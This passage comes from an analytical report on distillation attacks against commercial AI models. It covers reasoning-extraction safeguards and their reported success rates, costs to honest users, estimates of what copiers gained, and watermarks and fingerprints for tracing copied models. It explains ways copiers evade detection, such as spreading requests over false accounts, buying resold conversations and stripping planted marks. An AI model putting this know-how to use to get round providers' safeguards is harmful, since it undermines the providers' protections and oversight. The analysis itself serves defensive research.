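If a copier splits a campaign among several providers, none of them sees all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share technical indicators with other companies, and in some cases Anthropic's partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The agencies want providers to compare records with cloud platforms and with the aggregators that offer many companies' models through one interface. These aggregators automatically strip user metadata, so a provider that receives traffic through them loses much of the information it would use to link accounts.

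Detection has become faster, at least in the best cases. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic sometimes bans fraudulent accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins. A network of 20,000 accounts that each send one request a minute could still collect 2.4 million replies in two hours. But 20,000 accounts starting up together are easy to spot, and a copier who wants to stay hidden has to send far fewer requests. So even imperfect detection can slow copying, though nobody has published by how much.

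### The results that Anthropic and OpenAI claim

Hidden reasoning could previously be recovered from both companies' models, and both have since strengthened its protection. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggests distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens.

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic credits three kinds of measure. It controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs the classifiers, and restricts persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The company says the system is roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

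If the cut is 90%, the low end of Anthropic's published range, a copier needs ten times as many attempts to get as much reasoning as before, and at the high end, 99%, a hundred times as many. A reader can't tell from the range which of these situations a well-funded laboratory is in.

OpenAI's figures, published on 20 November, come from an internal test and not from live traffic. Automated attackers, built on six different models, adapted their attempts to how the system responded. OKDIARIO gives the average success rates for two kinds of attack:

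| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. That average has risen from about 2 to 500 for reasoning from an earlier request, and from about 4 to 111 for reasoning from the current request. A copier who doesn't care which request the reasoning came from will choose whichever attack is easier. The easier attack used to succeed 54.0% of the time and now succeeds 0.9% of the time, so the copier needs about 60 times as many attempts. This is less than the 270-fold increase implied by the first row, but much more than the doubling of calls that nearly defeated the weaker settings of antidistillation sampling.

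One of the attacking models may have succeeded more often than the averages suggest. If OpenAI averaged over the six attacking models and five of them failed completely, the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time in the first test and 5.4% in the second. A copier would use that sixth model. A real copier can also spend months and combine people with automated tools, which a test of fixed length can't reproduce.

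Both companies measured how much hidden reasoning gets out, not how much a student model learns. Even if a provider blocked extraction completely, a copier would still have the answers, summaries and actions, and Kopiczko and colleagues' small agent learned a good deal from such outputs.

### What the companies can't count

Anthropic measured this result itself, and nobody has audited it independently, as KultureGeek points out. Outside teams tested the classifiers, and Anthropic then corrected the weaknesses they found. That is better than testing only in-house, but the classifiers are only one component, so testing them doesn't verify the headline figure.

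A more basic problem with that figure is that Anthropic can count only the copying of reasoning that it detects, and an attempt that escapes its filters may also escape its count. Suppose, in an invented example, that copiers were extracting 100 units of reasoning a month and Anthropic saw 80 of them. After the new measures it sees 4, a fall of 95%. If copiers have meanwhile moved some of their work to methods that Anthropic doesn't notice, and the unseen part has grown from 20 to 40, the true total has fallen from 100 to 44, or by 56%. The unseen part could just as well have shrunk, because general measures such as caps on use also hinder copiers whom nobody has spotted.

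A provider could estimate how much copying it misses by paying outsiders to run copying campaigns on its service without telling its detection staff, then recording how many the staff found and how long they took. If the staff missed 6 of 20 campaigns, the provider would know roughly how much to correct its count of copying campaigns, at least for copiers who work the way the testers did.

Copying may drop on one platform because copiers have moved to another provider rather than given up, as KultureGeek notes, and the agencies describe copiers who switch routes automatically. This is still a success for the provider they leave, since its own model becomes harder to copy. But it does little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading if another company's model is nearly as good and less well protected.

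The results are also recent. Anthropic tightened the first of its rules on reasoning for accounts created from 31 August, six weeks before it published the figures. According to Clubic, the company acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques. Earlier defenses failed quickly once people studied them, so figures collected after a year of attempts to get round these protections would be a better measure of how well they work.

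### Conversations that copiers buy

All of these checks look for the copier's accounts or for requests the copier wrote. A copier can avoid them by buying conversations that other people have already had with the model.

A proxy service that resells access, for example, passes its customers' prompts to the provider and the replies back, so it can keep copies of both and sell them. Other businesses can do the same, including any company whose app sends its users' questions to someone else's model. Looking for networks of false accounts, as the agencies advise, might expose an unauthorised reseller, but it wouldn't expose an ordinary app with a valid account, because the app's traffic comes from real people asking about real problems.

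Something close to this may already happen when a developer answers its own users with a rival's model. Anthropic says that someone routed queries meant for Moonshot's Kimi models to Claude. The Tribune reports that one of them was an inquiry linked to China's People's Liberation Army about analysing closed-circuit television footage. Whoever handles such traffic has Claude's replies to real users' questions, and doesn't need to invent questions in order to copy the model. Nobody knows how many conversations change hands in these ways, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI can't include sales made outside their services.

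Bought conversations have drawbacks as training data because the buyer can't choose the questions, ask again after a wrong answer or set the first words of a reply. In Libon and colleagues' threat model, the buyer has many prompts and exactly one query for each. This is the passive attacker of the early experiments, although the buyer can still clean up and reword the text afterwards.

Altered replies don't work well against someone who buys them from ordinary customers, because a provider alters replies only for accounts it suspects, and it has no reason to suspect these customers. Linked seeds don't help either, because they rely on one copier asking the same thing through many accounts. Hiding the reasoning does work, because ordinary customers never receive it and so can't sell it. It is the only defense in service that protects equally well against a buyer and a copier with 20,000 accounts,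 provided customers can't extract the reasoning themselves.

### What honest customers pay

Even with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, many of the requests a classifier blocks can be honest if copying is rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are attempts to extract reasoning, a classifier that catches 99% of them blocks 990. If it also blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 honest requests, it stops 999 of those, so about half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers. If only 100 in a million were attempts, about nine in ten would. Anthropic gives 0.1% as an upper limit, so the real share of honest requests among those blocked may be smaller.

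The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Someone who translates recipes will probably never trigger a filter against revealing reasoning, while a teacher who wants every step of a proof, or a researcher who studies how models reason, might trigger it regularly. The risk of a wrongful block also grows with the length of a task. If each request in an agent's session had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 300 requests would have about a 26% chance of at least one block.

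Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, even when the model generates no reply, according to Clubic. The aim is to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, which probably works best against attacks that need hundreds of tries for each success. KultureGeek reports that the charge applies only where Anthropic believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. Honest customers will still pay for requests blocked by mistake, though rarely.

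Customers have also lost some of their ability to edit earlier parts of long conversations with a model, which developers often do to delete old search results, for instance. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, that new API accounts can no longer make such edits around a block of reasoning on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Anthropic accepts that such editing has legitimate uses and says it still supports them through other adjustments. Clubic reports that several developers have had to change their software.

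OpenAI described similar restrictions for its GPT-6.2 models in November, so a developer who uses both companies' models must now follow two sets of rules. Anthropic introduced its rule first for new accounts, which keeps existing customers' software from suddenly breaking. It also lets copiers avoid the rule if they can get hold of older accounts, which may be one reason the newest models have no exemption.

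Anthropic bills Claude's thinking tokens as output tokens, whether or not it returns the text of the thinking. If a 500-token reply follows 2,500 tokens of hidden thinking, the customer pays for 3,000 tokens but can read only the reply and perhaps a summary of the thinking. The thinking takes real computing work and improves the answer, but customers can't check for themselves how much of it took place.

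Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers had most often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. People with little money also get access through these routes. When Anthropic bans a proxy service's accounts, the service's ordinary users lose access too, though most of them were breaking Anthropic's regional rules.

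Providers also lose money by turning customers away. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $5 million. A company that accepts such losses presumably believes the copying is real and does more harm than the lost sales. This is some of the better evidence that the February accusations were sincere, though it doesn't show that every banned account belonged to a copier.

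### Altered and decoy replies in service

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to reduce what they gain, in addition to detecting copying and sharing intelligence. Researchers have tested this kind of output-level defense, which providers would apply here to selected accounts.

Altering a copier's replies works only if the provider can identify most of the copier's traffic, since Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that altering half or less of the replies did student models almost no harm. A provider that can identify the traffic could also block it. The advantage of altering replies is that a copier who doesn't notice may waste weeks on bad data, while one who sees a block opens a new account at once. But the agencies report that copiers test for such countermeasures.

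A subtly worse answer also harms an honest customer flagged by mistake more than a block would. A blocked customer knows something went wrong and can complain or try another model, but someone who receives a subtly worse answer may act on it. With the error rates in the example above, as many honest requests as copying attempts would get altered replies.

At least one company has announced hidden interventions in a deployed model, though for a different purpose. In June 2026, the developer and writer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to limit how far Claude Fable 5 helps people build competing models. The interventions could include changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activations, the technique Ngo and Chattopadhyay use. Users would not see them, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison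 believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions.

In the same passage, Anthropic says that its measures against distillation are visible to the user. So the company was willing to secretly degrade a model's help, but at that point it did not do so to copiers. The passage Willison quotes gives no reason. One possible reason is that copying attempts are harder to tell from ordinary use than work on a rival model is, which would make mistakes more harmful if the measures were hidden.

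The evidence for decoys is weaker still. An unsigned analysis, LocoreMind's *Security Deep Dive*, describes code for planting false tool definitions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A coding agent receives a list of the tools it may call, so false entries would appear in any sessions that a copier recorded. A student model trained on those sessions might try to use tools that don't exist. The same analysis reports that the feature is switched off in the public build and runs only in Anthropic's internal builds. Even if the description is accurate, a copier could probably remove most decoys by deleting every tool that the model never called.

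## How much copied models have gained from outputs

Anthropic and OpenAI have published counts of accounts, exchanges and extraction attempts. These counts don't measure how much the copiers' models improved, which is the most that any defense could prevent.

### Imitation models in 2023

In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written for less than $500. A few weeks later, a team from several universities trained Vicuna, which has 13 billion parameters, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost about $300. As graded by GPT-4, Vicuna's replies had about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's.

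In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could be copied at low cost. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks, these models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. With more imitation data, they got worse at factual questions. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and raters who didn't check the facts couldn't tell the difference.

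Going by these results, a defense for ChatGPT in 2023 would mostly have protected its writing style. But the students were weak to begin with, and most of their training data was ordinary chat with little reasoning.

### What reasoning traces added

For the 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Qwen solved 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before this training and 15 after it, or 17 when the researchers made it keep reasoning instead of stopping early. A thousand traces can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught Qwen to reason for longer and make better use of what it already knew.

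DeepSeek's R1 paper more directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning, using two 32-billion-parameter models. The one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the one fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from R1 scored 72.6%. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning traces, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers their models' full traces.

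Google used to show its models' reasoning but later hid it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. He says this in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which also contains the most widely used estimate of how much text the copiers obtained.

### How much text the reported campaigns could yield

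Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compares this with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, and says ten times as much would be reasonable.

CNAS compares Lambert's total with a smaller figure, Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. Its analysts write that even split three ways, the total would exceed this "by orders of magnitude." A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is roughly one order of magnitude. The companies also didn't split the total evenly, so the table applies Lambert's range to each company's own exchange count. The last column replaces that range with an assumed 1,000 tokens of new text per exchange.

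| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 each | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set | New text, at 1,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 | 0.15 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 | 3.4 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 | 13 billion |

The last column matters because a model has no memory between calls, so a coding agent normally resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose a session starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and the model adds 1,000 tokens in each of 20 calls. Even if the tools return nothing, the model processes 310,000 tokens over the session, or 15,500 per exchange, well inside Lambert's range. Only 20,000 of those tokens are new text from the model, which is what the student learns from, and the rest are mostly repetition.

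It isn't clear whether Lambert meant to include re-sent text. If he did, the volumes for training are perhaps a tenth of what people quote. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies they accuse, which also fits a lower figure better, though they may be using the phrase loosely.

Other assumptions push the estimate in both directions:

- Anthropic counted only what it detected on its own service, and the same companies allegedly copied other providers too. This makes the table too low.
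- Some exchanges may have been ordinary use. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. This makes the table too high.
- Copiers discard bad, duplicate or failed replies, and nobody outside knows how many.
- The visible text mostly leaves out the full reasoning, except where an attacker managed to extract it.

Even if each exchange has only 1,000 tokens, MiniMax's exchanges contain about twice as much text as R1's fine-tuning set and about two thirds as much as Olmo 3's. Moonshot's contain about half as much as R1's. Counting tasks instead of tokens gives a similar result. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. At 20 calls per session, MiniMax's exchanges amount to 650,000 sessions and Moonshot's to 170,000. So MiniMax could have built most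 of a fine-tuning set from Claude alone, while DeepSeek could have built only a small fraction of one.

Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have had a negligible effect on its next model. In some of them Claude graded answers, and those grades might help more per token than text for fine-tuning. But a hypothetical full reinforcement learning run with 100,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 10 passes over the set would need 16 million grades, and the exchanges would cover less than 1% of them. The exchanges could still have been enough for DeepSeek to train its own grader. Lambert considers that kind of use likely but expects little from it.

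The volume of outputs a model trains on only roughly indicates how much it gains, as the contrast between *s1* and the imitation models of 2023 shows. Lambert adds that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The three American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how the accused companies develop models, and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the outputs badly enough to evade bans, but the agencies don't compare any model trained with the outputs to one trained without them.

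The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data the company obtained by distillation. Buying that data can't have cost much. At an assumed $60 per million tokens, R1's whole fine-tuning set would have cost about $384,000, or 7% of the published figure. Producing the data without a teacher model might have cost far more, and the agencies probably mean that cost, but nobody has published an estimate of it.

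CNAS argues that copying on this scale would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help the companies, which are skilled, well-funded and in fierce competition. This is a fair inference, but the gain need not have been large. At the five cents per exchange assumed earlier, all 16 million exchanges cost about $800,000, which a company would spend on a modest improvement.

CNAS's other evidence is more informative. China has few firms that sell expert-written training data or practice environments for reinforcement learning, while American developers rely on such firms. If these alternatives are scarce, a teacher model's outputs are worth more to a Chinese developer than to an American one. CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." His remark is suggestive, but he gave no measurement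 either.

Lambert accepts that the volume of outputs MiniMax and Moonshot obtained could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. His main reason is that reinforcement learning requires the student to make its own attempts. Generating these takes up most of the computing, and another company's replies can't replace them. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies have a large lead. There, a first batch of a strong model's solutions gives the student a starting point for a long process of generating, filtering and reinforcement learning.

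Javaheri and colleagues' experiments support only part of this, since their student models still benefited from learning from a teacher before reinforcement learning. But those models were tiny, so it is unclear how much of that benefit would remain after the much longer training of a commercial model.

Lambert also reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models in their training recipes, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better as a teacher. If that holds for commercial developers, blocking access to one leading model would set them back less than the agencies assume. Lambert has a stake in the matter because he builds open models with synthetic data. But Toner expressed a similar view, telling the Senate that distillation gives Chinese developers a boost, though it is unlikely to be the primary reason they keep up.

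The Chinese government rejects the accusations but says little about how much the models gained. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who calls the accusations groundless and without legal basis, describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, and says that American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. This is more a defence of the practice than a denial that it happened. The foreign ministry credits "self-reliance" for China's progress, Gokce (2026) reports in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*. The companies have said less. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and DeepSeek's earlier denial covers only R1.

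### The case of Kimi K3

The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. The agencies repeated the claim in September.

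In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counts only 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3. Lambert thinks that was too little time for Fable to have mattered, because so much work follows a first round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could have added some Fable data in the last weeks, and MiniMax had shown that a copier can redirect its traffic to a new model within a day. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model that size takes months to train, so Fable can't account for most of K3's ability. Older Claude models had more time to contribute.

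Users also posted a screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert attributes such slips to training on another model's text, and thinks they are more likely when the text includes that model's reasoning. They are evidence that K3 learned from Claude's text, on purpose or from the web, but they don't measure what it gained, because a model could pick up the name from a small, useless batch of data or gain a lot from a batch with the name removed. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and that some credited the model's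 technical innovations.

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's tests, but that does not settle the question in Moonshot's favour either, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Lambert says a Claude Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

### The lag of open models

The leading open-weight models in 2026, whose parameters are public, came mostly from companies on the agencies' list. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how far open models trail the best closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

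The gap was six months on a stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher outright. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on that test.

The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average lag of seven months since 2023 for Chinese models, while Epoch found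 three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025. The two figures cover different sets of models.

We would expect a short lag if copying worked well, but nobody has observed how far behind these developers would be without it. Epoch's figure of four months is compatible with distillation having saved them two months, if they would otherwise have trailed by six, or about two weeks, if they would otherwise have trailed by four and a half.

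According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, developers with less computing power can keep up by using better algorithms and data, copying a rival's innovations, or training on a rival's outputs. Leading American companies can use better algorithms too, so these shorten the lag behind them only if they help the poorer developers more. Smuggled chips would also shorten it. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closest to American ones on science and programming tests and lag more on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if science and programming skills are easier to extract, but so would spending limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

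The change in the gap over time doesn't show how much copying helps either. The gap grew from three months to four as the reported campaigns grew. This could mean that copying achieves little, but it could equally mean that the closed developers sped up and copying kept the gap from growing further.

### What would settle the size of the gain

The ideal experiment would be to train a Chinese developer's model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and change nothing else. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the starting model, the developer's own data and the distilled data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

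A cheaper version would skip the repeated pre-training. Researchers could make several copies of one strong open model whose training recipe is public, such as Olmo 3. They would fine-tune one copy on data the model wrote itself, another on replies from the best open models, and a third on what a closed provider returns to customers. Every copy would then go through the same long reinforcement learning, and the researchers would compare them on private benchmarks. The difference between the second and third copies would be the most useful result, because a defense on one closed model can't stop a copier from using open ones. This design would not measure anything that distilled text adds in pre-training. It would also provide little evidence about using a teacher as a grader on very long tasks, where CNAS expects the effects to differ.

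Existing records could narrow the range sooner. Anthropic could replace the most uncertain assumption in the table by stating how many tokens its models generated in each campaign, excluding the text customers sent. The accused developers could publish how much of their fine-tuning data came from each outside model. They have probably also compared models trained with and without that data, since developers routinely test whether a dataset helps before using it at scale.

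The protections that Anthropic and OpenAI added in the second half of 2026 may provide a rough natural experiment. If copiers' development depends mainly on American outputs, their next models should fall further behind, mainly in skills that can't be learned from open models. This could take a while to appear, because copiers can keep training on replies they have already stored.

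## Tracing a copied model through watermarks and fingerprints

A provider can let a student model learn normally from its replies but plant a mark in them that the student picks up. Researchers call the pattern in the text a watermark, and often call the trace it leaves in a model trained on that text a fingerprint. The provider tries to prove afterwards that copying happened, rather than prevent it.

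### How a watermark gets into text

The best-studied watermarking method favours some tokens over others at every step. Before the model chooses a token, the provider's software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which always returns the same random-looking number for the same input. That number determines which part of the vocabulary is favoured. The software adds a constant δ to the scores of the favoured tokens, then draws the next token as usual.

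Suppose the model is equally likely to write "cold" or "chilly" next, and the key favours "chilly". With δ = 1, the watermark multiplies the odds of "chilly" by e ≈ 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If the model had given "chilly" only a 1% chance, the same boost would raise it to about 2.7%. The watermark therefore has most of its effect where several words are about equally likely. The key favours different tokens after different words, so a reader sees no overused word, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear.

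Other watermarks don't change how likely each word is to be chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, that uses a key instead of random numbers to choose between candidate words, so the sequence of choices matches the key. Google DeepMind served text marked this way to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's rules on marking AI-generated text, and doesn't present it as a defense against copying.

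### Why a student inherits the mark

If marked replies contain "chilly" after certain words unusually often, a student model fine-tuned on them learns that preference without needing the watermark key. It learns thousands of such small preferences, each tied to a short run of words in its training data. After runs of words that never appeared in the marked text, its output shows no such pattern, because the favoured tokens there are unrelated to the ones it learned.

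Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a tester can detect the inherited watermark even when only a small share of the student's training data was marked. They called this effect radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images. They generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with Llama-2-chat-7B as the teacher, then trained an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs.

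An ordinary watermark detector failed on the student's writing because the inherited signal was too weak. Sander and colleagues instead gave the student watermarked text from the teacher and checked which tokens it predicted next. This tested the student after runs of words where it might have learned a preference, but it requires access to the student's predictions. When they could only send prompts, they scored the student's answers and counted only the tokens that followed such runs.

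A p-value measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability that a model never trained on marked text would score at least as high by chance.

| Access to the suspect model | Does the tester have the suspect's training text? | Marked share of training data | p-value below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full predictions | Yes | 1% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Replies only | Yes | 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Full predictions | No | 5% | 10⁻⁵ |
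| Replies only | No | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

If a copier spreads requests over many false accounts, the provider won't have the training text, so the last two rows are the realistic cases. The test in the last row required the suspect model to generate about 1.5 million tokens, which costs a few dollars at ordinary prices.

The watermark had almost no effect on the student's performance. The student's average score over four benchmarks was 15.8 when none of its training data was watermarked and 15.7 when all of it was. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three different watermarks also passed to students in distillation, but its test used the students' own training traces and full access to their predictions, which are the easiest conditions for detection.

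### The test in numbers

Suppose the key favours half of all tokens at each step, and a suspect model picks favoured tokens 52% of the time over 10,000 independent tokens. A model that never saw the marked text would pick about 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. The suspect picked 5,200, so

z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4

A result at least 4 standard deviations above the average happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

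The test weakens quickly as the excess shrinks. At 51%, the same 10,000 tokens give only 2 standard deviations, which an innocent model reaches about 2% of the time. The tester needs 40,000 tokens to get back to 4 standard deviations, and at 50.1% it takes 4 million. Halving the excess quadruples the number of tokens needed. Testing an open model this way only takes more computing time, but a company that notices millions of strange requests can cut off the tester.

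The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent. If the 10,000 tokens were 2,500 different cases, each repeated four times with the same outcome, 52% would be only 2 standard deviations above chance. Sander and colleagues ran into a worse version of this problem when they gave marked questions to a model that had never trained on marked text. The model repeated phrases from the questions in its answers, and the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have been very strong but false evidence of copying. When they stopped counting repeated cases and phrases already in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected without such training.

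Testing more models or more keys also raises the risk of a false match. If a provider gave each of 1,000 groups of accounts its own key and tested an innocent model against all of them, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one match with a p-value of 3 in 100,000 or lower.

### Fingerprints designed for the student

An ordinary watermark is meant to make text detectable, and a student picks it up as a side effect. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed for the student to learn. It adapts antidistillation sampling, which looks for tokens that would make a proxy student worse at its task. The new method instead looks for tokens that would make the proxy choose more favoured tokens after training on them.

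Calculating this exactly for every token would take too long, but Xu and colleagues derive a simple approximation. If q(t) is the proxy's probability for token t, and L is the total probability that it gives to all favoured tokens, the adjustment to the teacher's score is proportional to

Δ(t) = q(t) · (1 − L) if t is favoured, and −q(t) · L if it isn't

Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "hence" 0.01 and "thus" 0.3, and the key favours "so" and "hence". Then L is 0.61, and the adjustments are about +0.23 for "so", +0.004 for "hence" and −0.18 for "thus". An ordinary watermark would boost "so" and "hence" equally, but this one barely boosts "hence", because pushing the teacher toward an unlikely word damages the text and teaches the student little.

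Xu and colleagues tested the method with the 7-billion-parameter teacher from the antidistillation sampling experiments. They trained 100 students on marked solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest version of the test, the student and the proxy came from different model families, and the tester could see only the student's replies, not its training text. With a threshold strict enough that no student trained on unmarked solutions was flagged, the new fingerprint detected 55% of the students trained on marked solutions, and the ordinary watermark detected 24%.

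A test that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A better safeguard is the formula that Xu and colleagues use for the p-value, exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of tokens, g is the share of tokens the watermark favours, and γ is the share expected by chance. If the tokens are independent, this formula never understates the risk of a false alarm. When 52% of 10,000 tokens are favoured and chance would give 50%, the p-value is about 3 in 10,000, ten times that of the standard calculation.

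Both marks make the teacher much less accurate for customers. It scored 67% with the new fingerprint and 66% with the ordinary watermark, compared with 87% to 89% undefended in the other experiments. The provider would therefore lose about a quarter of the teacher's accuracy and still miss almost half of the copies. Sander and colleagues got much stronger evidence with a weaker mark, probably because they had far more training text and because general conversation allows more freedom in word choice than school mathematics. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the traffic they suspect. Their fingerprint weakens as the marked share of the training data falls, so selective marking works only if the provider detects a good part of the copier's requests.

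### A planted phrase

A mark can also be a fact that no model would otherwise know. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues inserted "x137 = 666" into 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces. To test a suspect model, they prompted it with "x137 =" and checked whether it answered "666".

With five queries, this method identified the marked student in 100 of 100 trials for Llama-3.1-8B, 98 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55 for Llama-3.2-3B. With 20 queries, it identified each of the three students in at least 99 of 100 trials. Five queries produced no false alarms, but 20 queries falsely flagged an unmarked Llama-3.1-8B student in 2 of 100 trials. The false alarms may have occurred because a model could produce 666 unprompted, and a long random string would be less likely to appear by chance. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8%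 to 91.0%, much as it did when the same rewriter was weakening students.

This is far more efficient than counting favoured tokens. With the same 20 queries, the token-counting test left an ordinary watermark almost undetected in two of the three student models, though that test needs many more tokens than 20 replies contain.

A copier that finds the phrase can delete it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tried deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and paraphrasing the traces with Parrot. The mark survived both, and the student's maths got worse. But they assumed the copier doesn't know the phrase, and a copier could find it by counting. If "x137" appears in 1,000 of 10,000 solutions to unrelated problems, a list of common strings will show it, and the copier can remove it without harming the solutions. A strong language model told to drop irrelevant remarks would probably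 remove it too, as one did with the distractions that Ngo and Chattopadhyay added.

Marks that read like normal text are harder to filter out. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, write passages about an invented thing and its attributes, and later question the suspected model about it. They designed this for owners of copyrighted text. A provider that put invented facts into its replies would mislead its customers, which is worse than giving them an odd equation.

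### Marks in grades

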